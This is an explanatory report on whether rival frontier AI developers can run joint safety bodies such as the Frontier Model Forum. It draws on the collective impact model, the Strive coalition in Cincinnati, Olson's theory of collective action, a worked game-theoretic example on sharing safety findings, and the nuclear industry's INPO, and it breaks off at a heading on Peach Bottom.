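# Coalitions of competing AI developers: how they are organised and whether they can work

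## The collective impact model and the problem of rival members

A frontier developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Only a handful exist, and they compete for the same customers, researchers and computing power. Several also fund joint bodies that work on the safety of their models. The best known is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023. Staff from the member firms meet there to exchange findings and discuss common practices, even though their employers treat much of the same knowledge as a trade secret. Can firms that compete on products and information run a joint safety body, and if so, how much can it do?

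Organisers in social policy have spent years on a similar problem, getting many independent organisations to work on one thing together. The most influential model comes from *Collective Impact* (Kania and Kramer, 2011), an article by two consultants who had studied local coalitions in education, public health and river restoration. *Collective Impact* contrasts its approach with "isolated impact", in which funders look for the one charity with the best programme and hope that it grows. Kania and Kramer accept that a single organisation can build a hospital or fund scholarships, because someone already knows the answer and has the means to carry it out. They think a coalition makes sense where nobody knows the answer beforehand and no single body has the authority to impose one. AI safety fits that description fairly well, because nobody has a settled method for making a very capable model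 safe and no company controls what the others release.

### The five conditions

Kania and Kramer found five conditions that successful coalitions typically met.

1. A common agenda: all members agree on what the problem is and on a joint approach to it. The Elizabeth River Project, which set out to clean up a polluted river in Virginia, brought more than 100 parties, including the US Navy and local businesses, to a single 18-point plan.
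2. Shared measurement: members define and report the same short list of indicators in the same way. In Strive, an education coalition in Cincinnati, all the preschool programmes agreed to measure their results on the same criteria, and so discovered that children slipped back in the summer before kindergarten.
3. Mutually reinforcing activities: each member does what it is good at, within the common plan. On the Elizabeth River one group built support among residents, another recruited industrial firms willing to cut their pollution, and a third coordinated the science.
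4. Continuous communication: members meet often enough, over years, to learn that the others will treat their interests fairly. Strive's working networks met for two hours every two weeks.
5. A secretariat, which Kania and Kramer call the backbone organisation: paid staff, separate from the members, run the coalition between meetings. Strive reduced the starting team to a project manager, a data manager and a facilitator.

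The model's conditions are demanding. Members can disagree about much else, but they must agree on the main goals, and Kania and Kramer regard that agreement as illusory until members also agree how to measure success. In the coalitions they studied, chief executives attended meetings in person, monthly or even fortnightly, and could not send a deputy.

Shared measurement causes the most trouble. Hanleybrown, Kania and Kramer, in a 2012 follow-up in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, attribute this to members' competing priorities and to each member's fear that common figures will make it look worse than the others. In Calgary, agencies and funders working on homelessness found that they were using thousands of separate measures and defined "chronic" homelessness differently. They cut the list to eight measures with written definitions, and agreed on privacy rules that let them share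 data. AI companies that each define "dangerous capability" in their own safety policy face a similar problem.

About three years after the term "collective impact" was introduced, *Collective Insights on Collective Impact*, a practitioner-written supplement to Stanford Social Innovation Review, complained that people were applying it to collaborations of every kind, many of which lacked the five conditions. A coalition made up only of AI companies does not qualify, however well it runs, because Kania and Kramer define collective impact as a commitment by actors from different sectors. The five conditions are still a useful yardstick for such a coalition because they can be checked one at a time, but meeting them does not guarantee results. Kania and Kramer themselves called the evidence limited in 2011, and later research on the Cincinnati coalition has made it harder to interpret.

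### What a secretariat does

The 2012 follow-up lists six functions of a secretariat: giving the coalition overall direction, keeping members talking to one another, collecting and analysing data, handling communications, coordinating outreach to the wider community and raising money. For a coalition of AI developers, the data function would mean running safety tests or collating their results, and keeping members talking would include having a lawyer review the agenda.

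A steering committee of chief executives sets the agenda, working groups do most of the substantive work, and the secretariat carries results between them. The Global Alliance for Improved Nutrition, for example, had a secretariat of 100 people and 15 working groups. Strive was much smaller. It spent $1.5 million a year to coordinate some 300 organisations, about 0.02 per cent of their combined budgets of $7 billion. The 2012 article gives "less than 1 percent" of members' budgets as typical. Cost is therefore rarely the main obstacle for rich members, though Strive had trouble raising money because funders dislike paying for overhead.

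Neutrality is harder to secure. The follow-up article says it is highly important that members see the secretariat as neutral, and it calls for a director who can mobilise people without pushing a plan of their own or taking credit. That job is difficult even among charities. In an industry body, the director may depend on the two or three largest competitors for the budget, and some of the technical staff may have come from one of them and expect to return.

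### Four forms of joint body

Companies that want to work together on safety can use several legal and organisational forms, which differ mainly in who funds the joint body, who votes and whom it can punish.

| Form | Who pays | Who votes | Whom it can punish, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade association | Member firms, through dues | Member firms, usually through a board that they fill | Its own members, rarely with more than expulsion |
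| Technical consortium | Member firms and institutes, through dues and engineers' time | Members, often in working groups | Anyone who wants its mark or a place in its published results, by refusing either |
| Mixed body with civil society | Mostly firms, often with foundations | Firms and outside groups, each with seats | Company members, by a critical assessment or expulsion |
| Self-regulatory organisation | Firms in the industry, through fees they can hardly avoid | A board drawn from the industry, often with public members | Any firm under its rules, by fines, suspension or a ban, often with a government regulator behind it |

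The Frontier Model Forum is a trade association, a non-profit that firms in one industry fund to advance their common interests. MLCommons, which publishes benchmarks for AI systems, is a technical consortium. The Partnership on AI brings companies together with universities and campaign groups. The clearest American example of a self-regulatory organisation is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules for brokerage firms and can bar brokers from the industry. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

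These forms overlap in practice. A trade association can run a self-regulatory programme, and a consortium may have the tax status of a trade association. Each form also involves a trade-off. Outside groups make a mixed body more credible to the public, but a company will hesitate to describe an unpatched weakness in its model in front of campaigners. A trade association can keep that discussion private, but it has few ways to penalise a member that stays silent.

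The power to punish seems to matter a good deal. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) compare the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants on the industry's behalf, with Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme. Observers generally rate the nuclear institute as more successful. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the programme and impose real sanctions, though the two industries differ in many other ways.

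### Why rivals are harder to organise than charities

Charities also compete for grants, and Kania and Kramer report that many of the leaders in Strive first came to meetings in the hope of extra funding. But a charity seldom loses out when someone else solves the problem. When Cincinnati's preschools learned of the summer setback, they all introduced a short "summer bridge" session at the same time. No preschool was worse off because the others did the same, and average kindergarten readiness scores rose by 10 per cent in a year.

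An AI company that shares a safety finding can help its competitors. Suppose one developer works out how to stop a whole class of jailbreaks, which are repeatable techniques for making a model give what its safeguards should withhold. If it shares the method, a competitor saves weeks of work and may release its next model sooner. Sharing the method may also reveal how the first developer's safeguards work and where they used to fail.

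In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) observed that firms in a market want their group to shrink, because one firm's sale is another's lost sale, whereas a lobbying organisation welcomes newcomers, who share the costs without reducing the benefits. He called the first kind of benefit exclusive and the second inclusive. A joint safety body of AI companies can produce both. Public confidence that AI products are safe is inclusive, because all developers can benefit from it without using it up. The commercial lead that a firm gets from a safer or more dependable model is exclusive. The same research finding can add to both, so a firm's safety researchers and its sales department may disagree in good faith about whether to share it.

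Kania and Kramer give one example that involves direct competitors. Mars, the chocolate maker, wanted to raise the incomes of more than 500,000 poor cocoa farmers in Côte d'Ivoire, and had to work with other chocolate companies to reach farmers outside its own supply chain. Kania and Kramer call the shared work "pre-competitive" because it concerned plant stocks and farming methods, which are far removed from the products customers choose between. Some AI safety work is pre-competitive in the same way, such as developing a common vocabulary for describing incidents, but much of it is not, because the safeguards are part of the product.

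Rivals also have a reason to let others do the work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains that if a benefit reaches every member of a group, and a member's own contribution barely changes how much of it they get, that member does best by free-riding, which means contributing nothing and enjoying what the rest provide. If everyone reasons this way, nobody provides anything. Olson's central claim was that a common interest therefore does not guarantee common action, even when all the members see the interest clearly and agree on what to do about it.

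Under Olson's theory, small groups are more likely to cooperate, and the frontier developers are a small group. Olson's entry *collective action* (2008), in a dictionary of economics, gives the example of two large firms that would gain equally from the same tax loophole. Each firm gets half the benefit of its own lobbying, which may be enough to make some lobbying worthwhile. Each also notices what the other does, so they can bargain. Each member's share falls to a tenth in a group of ten identical members and to a millionth in a group of a million, where members no longer bargain.

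Small groups have their own weakness, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The member with the most at stake provides some of the common good for its own benefit. The smaller members then have more of it than they would have provided themselves, so they add nothing. The large member cannot credibly threaten to stop, because it would hurt itself most. If this holds for AI, one or two leading companies will supply most of the findings and money in any joint body, and will complain that the others contribute too little.

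Olson's remedy for larger groups is the selective incentive, a reward or penalty that depends on whether a member has contributed. Farm organisations tied insurance and cooperative rebates to membership, and unions made membership a condition of employment. A safety coalition can use its information as a selective incentive. It cannot stop a free-rider from benefiting from public trust in AI, but it can restrict its confidential reports to firms that file reports themselves. However, withholding reports leaves excluded developers more dangerous than they need to be, and their accidents harm everyone. Charities do not face this problem to the same degree.

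Some agreements are also illegal, because antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict competition, for instance on price, output or product releases. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is itself a collective action problem for the firms in it, and the public benefits when they fail to solve it. They propose that AI companies cooperate on how much they invest in safety while still competing in research and products. Joint testing of jailbreaks is usually well within the law, but a joint decision to hold back new models carries much more legal risk. A coalition of AI developers therefore has to take legal advice before its members discuss a timetable, whereas charities can agree to divide up a city between them without much thought.

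### Cooperation under the pressure of a race

Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, explain why the usual incentives for safe products may be weak in AI. Customers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product, and regulators lack the information to set good rules. If there is also an advantage to being first, each company gains by cutting its safety work to move faster, and the others cut theirs to keep up. The companies end up in roughly the same competitive positions as before, but with riskier systems. Askell and colleagues think that drug companies, which also want to reach the market early, avoid this outcome because regulation, liability and customers have together raised the minimum standard a firm must meet to compete.

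The argument depends on there being an advantage to coming first, as the paper acknowledges. In many markets the second or third entrant does better because it can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. The paper presents its analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases, in which coming first brings at least a moderate advantage.

They then ask what would make each firm more willing to develop responsibly on the understanding that the others will too. A firm is more willing if it trusts the others to do their part, stands to gain a lot from mutual cooperation, and would lose little by cooperating alone. It is also more willing if cheating brings little advantage and every firm expects to suffer when all cheat. These factors reinforce one another. For example, a firm that sees its rival gain from cooperating has more reason to trust that rival.

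### An illustrative example: sharing a safety finding

A small calculation shows how these factors interact. The numbers are invented, and only their relation to one another matters.

Two developers each make one safety finding per round. A firm that shares its finding loses c = 1, in staff time, legal review and competitive advantage, and the other firm gains b = 3. If both share, each ends the round with 3 − 1 = 2. If neither does, each has 0. If only one shares, it has −1 and the other has 3.

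In a single round, a firm does better by withholding, whatever its rival does. If the rival shares, the firm gets 3 by withholding and 2 by sharing. If the rival withholds, the firm gets 0 by withholding and −1 by sharing. Trust does not help here, because even a firm that is certain its rival will share gets 1 more by withholding.

Repetition changes this. Let the next round count d times as much as the present one, the round after that d × d, and so on, and suppose that if one firm catches the other withholding, the exchange ends for good. Let p be the chance that a firm which withholds is caught. With d = 0.8, a continuing exchange worth 2 per round has a value, from the next round onwards, of 2 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 8. By withholding once, a firm saves 1 now and puts 8 at risk with probability p. Sharing is the better choice if 8p is at least 1, that is, if p is at least 0.125. In general,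 sharing is stable when

p ≥ c(1 − d) / (d(b − c)).

So one chance in eight of getting caught is enough to sustain the exchange if the cost of sharing is low and the firms care about the future. If that cost doubles to c = 2, the required chance rises to 0.5. If the cost stays at 1 but the next round counts for only d = 0.4, it rises to 0.75. With both changes, the formula gives 3. No probability can exceed 1, so the exchange collapses however closely the firms watch each other. At the original cost and benefit, it also collapses once d falls below one third.

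A secretariat can work on both p and c. Detection is the harder of the two, because a company that says nothing about a discovery leaves no obvious trace. The staff can help by running the same attacks against every member's model. If one model resists an attack that breaks all the others, its owner probably knows something it has not reported. Shared measurement, which Kania and Kramer value partly because it lets members hold each other accountable, can therefore also help rivals detect unreported discoveries. To lower c, the staff can supply a standard report form, remove the reporting company's name, and have members sign an information-sharing agreement, a contract that fixes what they may tell one another, through which channel and for what use. Each firm then settles the legal questions once rather than for every finding.

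The race between the companies mainly affects d, which a secretariat can do very little to change. A firm that expects to pull decisively ahead within a year, or to run out of money, has little interest in what its rivals would share with it in year three. Askell and colleagues think that one-round games make the prospects look too bleak, since real companies interact repeatedly. But they add in a note that very rapid progress would make development more like a one-round game, and so weaken the reasons to cooperate. A close race may also raise c, because giving away a finding matters more when the competitor is only weeks behind. OpenAI tried to address this in advance. It pledged in 2018 that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. If others believed it, such a pledge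 would reduce what a cautious firm stands to lose by coming second.

The example simplifies two things that matter when designing a coalition. First, it assumes that withholding is unambiguous, so the other firm either sees it or misses it. Askell and colleagues warn that companies may fall short without meaning to, and that it may be unclear whether a firm has kept to an agreement. If the first offence ends the exchange, a single misunderstanding would destroy it, which is why they see strategic value in some forgiveness. Second, the example has only two firms. With five or six, the honest members cannot punish one free-rider by ending the exchange without also losing what they get from each other, a difficulty the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies in large groups generally. They need a penalty that falls on one member alone, such as suspension from the reports, and somebody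 with the authority to impose it.

### Questions to put to a coalition of rivals

The conditions of collective impact and the logic of the sharing example lead to much the same questions about any actual body.

- What goal did the members agree on, and does it oblige any of them to do something that it would not have done anyway?
- What do they measure in the same way, and who gets to see each member's results?
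- Who are the staff, who pays them, and how does the budget compare with the size of the job?
- What happens to a member that withholds information or breaks the rules, and how would anyone find out?
- What did rivalry do to the body: which subjects did members keep off the agenda, and who stayed outside or left?

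## StrivePartnership in Cincinnati and the evidence on collective impact

Most of those questions have clear answers for StrivePartnership, the Cincinnati education coalition that Kania and Kramer made their leading example. It began in 2006 with conversations between Nancy Zimpher, then president of the University of Cincinnati, and Chad Wick, then head of the education foundation KnowledgeWorks. The city's school superintendent soon joined them, followed by other universities, the Greater Cincinnati Foundation and the local United Way. Johnson, Jorgenson and colleagues count more than 2,100 local services for education, children or families in *"Strive" for College Access and Success*. Strive therefore set out to coordinate existing programmes rather than create new ones.

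The members agreed on five goals: children should be prepared for school, be supported inside and outside it, succeed academically, enrol in college, and graduate into a career. A one-page "roadmap" laid out the stages from birth to first job, with indicators for each. *Channeling Change*, the 2012 follow-up by Hanleybrown, Kania and Kramer in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports that Strive developed the roadmap in a few weeks. Agreeing to it was apparently much harder. Bridgespan, a consultancy that advises non-profits, reports in its *Case Study* that the core partners argued over the research and the local data for several years before they adopted the roadmap.

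Johnson and his co-authors describe three committees. A steering committee of 56 people met quarterly to give advice. An executive committee of 20, chaired by Zimpher's office, met monthly to make decisions, and its members had to attend in person. An operations committee prepared the executive committee's meetings. Johnson headed the operations committee as dean of education, so his account is an insider's. The substantive work was done in the Student Success Networks, groups of organisations doing the same kind of work, such as tutoring or early education.

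Strive accepted a network only if it aligned its work with the roadmap, admitted new partners as they appeared, found a sponsor on the executive committee, reported its progress regularly, and shared data for an annual public report card. Strive then endorsed networks in two stages. For the first, members had to show that they were working on one problem, agreed on the solutions, and would collect data on whether these helped. For the second, they had to show that earlier research supported their plan.

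Local funders gave organisations some reason to belong to Strive, which had no power to fine a school or close a charity. According to Kania and Kramer, the energy company Duke Energy asked grant applicants whether they belonged to the network, and the Greater Cincinnati Foundation adopted Strive's report card as its own measure of progress in education. This is close to what Olson called a selective incentive, because an organisation that stayed outside had a harder time raising money.

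Strive had a small staff, which Bridgespan lists as an executive director, two programme directors, a data director and two support staff, with part-time coaches and a hired government affairs consultant. KnowledgeWorks contributed $500,000 a year towards them. Strive's national offshoot, StriveTogether, now supports similar partnerships across the United States. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives their median budget as $1.5 million, the same figure Kania and Kramer gave for Cincinnati in 2011. Partnerships at StriveTogether's most advanced stage have a median budget of $8.9 million, so costs do not necessarily fall as partnerships gain experience.

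### What Strive's indicators can show

Kania and Kramer reported in 2011 that 34 of Strive's 53 indicators (64 per cent) had improved. Bridgespan counted 40 of 54 (74 per cent). The 2012 follow-up reported improvement in 81 per cent of 34 measures, up from 74 per cent a year before. If that 74 per cent is Bridgespan's figure, Strive had cut about 20 indicators between one report card and the next. It may have had good reasons, since a shorter list is easier to act on. But dropping indicators that are flat or falling raises the percentage without helping any child, so these figures do not form a single series.

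A count of rising indicators also gives a tiny gain the same weight as a large one. The indicators are related, since a school that teaches reading better will probably also raise its graduation rate. Ten improved indicators may therefore reflect two or three real changes.

Some of the improvement predates the coalition. Bridgespan credits Strive's partners with a 10 per cent rise in Cincinnati's graduation rate since 2003 and a 16 per cent rise in college enrolment in Covington, Kentucky, since 2004, but Strive was founded in 2006. Three years after that study, Bridgespan's *Cincinnati and Northern Kentucky* reported that the graduation rate had risen from 60 to 74 per cent between 2011 and 2014. College enrolment in Covington fell from 65 to 50 per cent in one year, back to about where it had started. Covington has only about 150 high-school graduates a year, so the fall amounts to about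 22 students. Bridgespan rightly warns against reading much into it, but the same caution applies to the earlier rise.

Kindergarten readiness was a headline measure on Strive's report card. Ohio's public schools had measured it with one literacy test since 2005, but the state replaced that test with a six-part assessment in the 2014–15 school year, as Case Western Reserve University's *School readiness 2014 data brief* (2014) explains. Scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

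Even a perfect series of figures would not show what would have happened without Strive, because a recovering economy, a new state policy or a change in which families live in the district can also move school results. Shumate and Cooper (2016), in *Collective Impact: What We Really Know*, a Northwestern University review, write that a better evaluation would require following the same students over time instead of comparing school averages, accounting for children maturing and for keener families choosing the better programmes, and introducing programmes in stages so that places still waiting can serve as a comparison. They add that few coalitions have the analysts for this.

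### The Greater Cincinnati Foundation's grants

In 2012, without waiting for such evidence, the Greater Cincinnati Foundation committed $3.5 million over five years to the long-term running costs of six coalitions' secretariats, including Strive's. It added a seventh coalition, for environmental sustainability, in 2014. Divided equally, the money comes to between $100,000 and $120,000 a year for each coalition.

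The foundation hired FSG, the consulting firm where Kania and Kramer had developed the collective impact model, to evaluate whether the grants had worked. FSG's account in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, which Kania co-wrote, is highly favourable. The evaluators reviewed documents, interviewed leaders and foundation staff, and surveyed participants. They found strong relationships between organisations, a high level of change in institutions and positive results for residents at every secretariat.

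Strive and an early-childhood coalition helped a campaign to win a levy of $15 million a year for preschool places. A workforce coalition connected manufacturers who could not find welders with a community college that could not fill its courses, and they designed a shorter and cheaper training programme. That coalition had served more than 10,000 people since 2008, and 78 per cent of them found jobs. FSG does not report how many similar people found jobs without the coalition's help, so the 78 per cent is weak evidence of its effect.

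FSG also reported that 91 per cent of Strive's 40 indicators were improving. *Greater Cincinnati recognized for improving outcomes for students across region*, StriveTogether's announcement marking ten years of the partnership, reports improvement in nearly 80 per cent of "key indicators". In the same announcement, StriveTogether, the national body that grew out of Strive, certified Strive as a "Proof Point".

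The evaluation did find weaknesses that all the secretariats shared. They seldom broke their results down by race, class or neighbourhood, and they gave residents too small a role in designing the work. They also needed more leaders who would put the whole system ahead of their own organisation.

### The 2018 study of 25 coalitions

The most thorough study of the model extended well beyond Cincinnati. In 2017 the Collective Impact Forum, a joint initiative of FSG and the Aspen Institute, hired two evaluation firms, ORS Impact and Spark Policy Institute, to find out to what extent and under what conditions collective impact changes life for a whole population. *When Collective Impact Has an Impact* (Stachowiak, Akey and colleagues, 2018) presents the results.

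The team invited nominations through FSG's blog, the Forum's mailing list and social media, and received more than 200 submissions. Coalitions could nominate themselves. To qualify, a coalition had to be in the United States or Canada, show clear evidence of at least two of the five conditions and have operated for more than three years. Thirty-nine coalitions qualified. Telephone screening and a review by an advisory committee, which also limited the number of StriveTogether members, reduced the list to 28, and 25 completed the first phase. For each, the team held two interviews and read plans, reports and data.

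They then chose eight for site visits, requiring each to have all five conditions in place and at least one verifiable improvement in its target population. They also scored how plausible it was that the coalition's work had led to the improvement.

At these eight sites the team used process tracing, a method for judging what caused an outcome in a single case. The analysts first wrote down the chain of events that members believed in: the conditions of collective impact led to early changes such as trust or political support, these led to changes in institutions, and those in turn led to better results for people. For each link they looked for rival explanations and then graded the evidence on four levels:

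1. The link is plausible, but the evidence neither proves nor disproves it.
2. The link is real, but the outcome might have happened anyway.
3. The link is real, and no rival explanation accounts for the outcome.
4. The evidence is "doubly decisive": the contribution is highly certain and no alternative exists. The team considered this almost unattainable in such complex settings.

In one case the members claimed that a common agenda, shared measurement and a secretariat had built political will. The rival explanation was that it had finally come from work on the problem that began in the 1980s. The analysts rejected this because the earlier work had achieved little until someone funded and led a secretariat. Their reasoning is sensible, but much of the evidence came from interviews and group discussions with people inside the coalition.

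Twenty of the 25 coalitions could show an improvement in their target population. The team concluded that collective impact had "undoubtedly" contributed to the improvement at all eight sites it visited, and at three of them it found no plausible alternative explanation. The Elizabeth River Project had gone beyond what environmental regulators required. Teenage births in Milwaukee had fallen further than the national trend. In Los Angeles, Home For Good had brought funders and agencies onto a common system for housing homeless veterans and the long-term homeless, which federal rules alone would not have produced.

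At the other five sites, collective impact was necessary but could not by itself explain the result. One was Communities That Care, a coalition in rural Massachusetts that Hanleybrown, Kania and Kramer had featured in 2012 for cutting teenage binge drinking by 31 per cent. The coalition reports that state and national trends account for roughly 80 per cent of the variation in teenagers' reported substance use.

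The evidence was also weaker at the end of the chain, the part that matters most. The links from the five conditions to early changes such as trust received the highest ratings. For the last link, from changed institutions to better lives, only four of the eight sites reached the third level, while three reached the second and one stayed at the first.

The study rated how fully each of the 25 coalitions had met the five conditions, and what went with meeting them.

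| Condition | Fully developed | Partly developed | Coalitions with the condition fully developed more often had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | 19 | 6 | strong governance and more complex programmes across sectors |
| Common agenda | 17 | 7 | changes in policy and in working practices |
| Mutually reinforcing activities | 13 | 12 | strong leadership and engagement across sectors |
| Shared measurement | 9 | 14 | explicit plans for using data |
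| Continuous communication | 7 | 17 | no clear difference |

The team called the secretariat and the common agenda foundational and advised new coalitions to build them first. Shared measurement was rarer, but the three sites with the strongest results relied on it more consistently than the other five. The five coalitions without any population change had developed the conditions less fully. They were also younger, and some had struggled to agree on an agenda, so the study could not show whether they were weak or needed more time.

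The eight-out-of-eight finding is very weak evidence, since the team chose those sites partly because the link it then tested seemed plausible there. The 20-out-of-25 finding is stronger, though its standard was fairly easy to meet. Suppose a coalition tracks five unrelated indicators, each as likely to rise as to fall. The chance that at least one rises is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 per cent. The study required a meaningful change and credible data, so luck is a less likely explanation, but it cannot be ruled out. Coalitions that had collapsed in their second year could not enter the sample, and those that felt they had failed were unlikely to nominate themselves.

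Stachowiak and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They state that they did not compare collective impact with other approaches or try to prove causation, and they disclose that Spark had served as the secretariat of several coalitions. The contract gave the evaluators full control over their methods. The study gives good evidence that coalitions with these five conditions can contribute to large improvements, but it cannot show how often they do, or whether a looser arrangement would have done as well.

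### Compared with what?

Shumate and Cooper had identified that gap two years earlier, in a review that grew out of a November 2015 meeting between scholars and the heads of national networks. They concluded that nobody yet knew whether the model worked better than any other approach. Most of the evidence came from case studies, and a feature that seems decisive in one success may also have been present in failures that nobody studied.

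Later work inside the StriveTogether network did not fill this gap in the evidence. The evaluation firm Equal Measure surveyed more than 4,000 members and local partners between 2015 and 2017 and collected data in ten communities. The network and its evaluator reported in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that communities with a stronger "civic infrastructure", which includes a shared vision, use of data and committed partners, tended to improve on short-term indicators such as school attendance. They concluded that collective impact works. But all the communities belonged to the network, and a town with capable leaders may well have both a good partnership and good schools even if the partnership did not improve the schools.

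Danielle Varda, who directed a centre for network research at the University of Colorado Denver, analysed 100 cross-sector networks with her team and compared those that used the collective impact model with those that did not. Varda (2017), in *Are Backbone Organizations Eroding the Norms that Make Networks Succeed?*, reports that the networks using the model were more confident about their shared mission but considered themselves far less likely to survive without funding. These are the networks' own judgements, and groups that already had a large grant may have been more inclined to adopt a model with paid staff. Still, the finding fits her wider experience of networks that dissolved when the money for the secretariat ran out.

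### Criticisms and revisions

Varda objects mainly to the secretariat. She argues that members cooperate because they share responsibility for running the network, and that a paid central body relieves them of it. She advised three secretariats that wanted to give up the role and found that most of their members were unwilling to take over the work. She also worries that foundations now pay for coordination with money that once went to services. She wants every secretariat to plan for its own exit. Here she draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who showed that people who share a fishery or a forest can often manage it themselves if they communicate, agree on rules and monitor one another.

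Other research, however, supports having a central body. Shumate and Cooper report that networks tend to produce better results for clients when they centralise services through one body, though small networks can often govern themselves. The 2018 study found that the secretariat was important at every site the researchers visited. The two positions are compatible if a central body makes a coalition more effective while someone pays for it, but more fragile once the funding ends.

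In *Collaborating for Equity and Justice* (2016), Tom Wolff and colleagues argue that a coalition set up from above by senior leaders is very unlikely ever to give residents real influence over its agenda and money (quoted in Varda). Strive's early committees, which included university presidents, foundation heads and executives, fit this description. Shumate and Cooper likewise call community engagement a blind spot of the collective impact model. They add that its promoters ignored decades of research on coalitions, so practitioners spent time and money solving problems that others had already solved.

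Advocates had also claimed more for the model than the evidence supported. Kania and Kramer conceded that the evidence was limited, but a year later they wrote with Hanleybrown that there was "no other way" for society to make large-scale progress on its urgent problems than for collective impact to become the accepted way of working.

Proponents of collective impact have revised the model. In *Essential Mindset Shifts for Collective Impact*, Kania, Hanleybrown and Juster asked coalitions to reconsider who takes part, how they work together and how progress happens. The field later added eight principles of practice to the five conditions, among them prioritising equity, including community members in the coalition and adapting to local circumstances. In 2021 the Collective Impact Forum rewrote the definition, replacing "important actors" with a network of community members, organisations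 and institutions that advances equity by learning together and aligning its work. These changes respond to Wolff's criticism much more than to Varda's, and they do not provide the missing comparison.

### What the model assumes about its members

Through all its revisions, the model was still meant for members from different sectors, who depend on one another for things they cannot do themselves. A foundation, for example, needs schools to teach reading. Kania and Kramer attribute the approach's power to this division of labour, not to the number of participants.

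Frontier developers are much more alike. They can divide up some safety work, but each needs most of the same skills in-house because each has its own model to protect.

The model also assumes that members lose little by being open. Strive could make data-sharing a condition of entry because the main obstacle was pupils' privacy, which the school district's lawyers could help to resolve. Even there, the charities had reason to hide their failures from their funders. Shumate and Cooper note that organisations often share less when a funder is present, because the funder may hold a poor result against them. An AI company has similar reason to hide failures from investors, customers and regulators, and it also has commercial reasons to keep its successes from rivals.

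## The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations: peer inspection after Three Mile Island

The companies that run American nuclear power plants are about as similar to one another as frontier AI developers are, and they have paid for a joint safety body since 1979. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year in response to the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO inspects every commercial nuclear plant in the country with the help of staff from other plants, and reports a confidential rating of each plant to its company's chief executive. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down, carries out its own inspections.

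### Why the operators founded it

The accident happened at one company's plant, but it threatened every operator's licence to run. Another one might have turned the public against all reactors, including the well-run ones. Joseph Rees named his 1994 study of the industry, *Hostages of Each Other*, after this predicament. INPO still makes this argument. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) quotes an INPO executive telling new reactor companies that a significant event at any plant, including theirs, creates problems for the whole industry.

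The operators also had a financial stake in one another's safety. Reddy, a writer on AI liability, explains that under the Price-Anderson Act each operator buys as much private insurance as it can get. If a major accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the licensed operators must pay a retrospective premium. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the federal regulator, thinks the operators realised only after Three Mile Island that they were in effect insuring one another.

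In 1979 utilities were not yet competing very hard. A typical utility had a regional monopoly and a state commission set its prices, so it lost few customers by helping another utility run its reactors better. In the sharing example from the first section, this means c was small, and d was high because reactors run for decades.

Electricity deregulation later weakened the first of these advantages. By early 2000, according to the industry's lobby NEI (2000), 24 states had restructured their electricity industries, and some nuclear operators now compete to sell power. INPO responded by limiting what members share. They exchange information about equipment failures and operating lessons but keep power market data private, and they may not use INPO's information to gain a competitive advantage. INPO reports that the sharing continued after deregulation. It has an interest in saying so, but every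 company licensed to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has remained a member throughout.

### Staff, money and control

In January 2025, INPO had 22 members and an operating budget of about $110 million, an average of roughly $5 million per member, according to its own account, which the NRC printed in *The United States of America Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Most of the budget came from dues, which depend on how many sites and reactors a member has. INPO had about 305 permanent employees, or 375 people including staff on loan, and expected members to lend another 650 for short assignments during 2025. Gallier reports that by January 2026 it had 300 permanent staff and about 60 on loan.

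Loaned employees stay for 18 to 24 months and make up about a third of the technical staff. Relying on them could compromise INPO's neutrality, since they will return to companies that it inspects. But they bring recent experience of running a plant, and take what they learned about other companies' methods back to their own.

INPO's board consists of its own chief executive and the chief executives of member companies. An advisory council of 10 to 15 people from outside the nuclear industry reviews INPO's work but does not control it. The members have therefore authorised a body they govern to criticise them, which works only if the chief executives want it to. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to the chief executives' participation and to harsh but private reviews, rather than to penalties or public embarrassment.

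### One inspection cycle

INPO first writes standards with its members' help. The main set covers 15 areas of a plant's performance, including maintenance, radiation protection and leadership. The standards deliberately go beyond what the law requires. Federal inspectors check whether a plant complies with specific regulations, while INPO assesses how close the plant comes to the industry's best practice. INPO also examines the company's head office.

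A team visits each plant about every two years. Full peer reviews, which INPO conducts under the programme of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, have historically involved 18 to 25 experts. Since 2021 INPO has alternated these with smaller visits by a basic team of four, including one member from another plant. Weaker plants get larger teams. The inspectors observe the plant beforehand at busy times, such as refuelling shutdowns, and watch operating crews deal with emergencies in a simulator.

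The team then rates the plant from 1 to 5 and presents its findings to the company's chief executive at an exit meeting. It also shares impressions it cannot yet document, so that the company can deal with problems before performance suffers. The company has to correct the weaknesses, and INPO checks that it has.

INPO also monitors the plants between visits. Members submit operating data every month, and INPO assigns one employee to about every six plants to watch for signs of decline. INPO puts each plant into one of three main categories according to how much attention it needs, with a "special focus" group for some of the worst cases. In January 2026, just under 70 per cent of plants were in the category needing least attention, and INPO wants to raise that to 90 per cent by 2030.

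A poor result also costs a company money. Members have authorised INPO to send its evaluation reports to their collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and INPO says its results affect insurance rates. This penalty falls only on the company with the poor result, and the sharing example had no such penalty. If the company still does nothing, INPO's chief executive raises the matter with the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. Suspension would be a severe threat if, as Devanney claims, a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

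### Peach Bottom, 1984–1988

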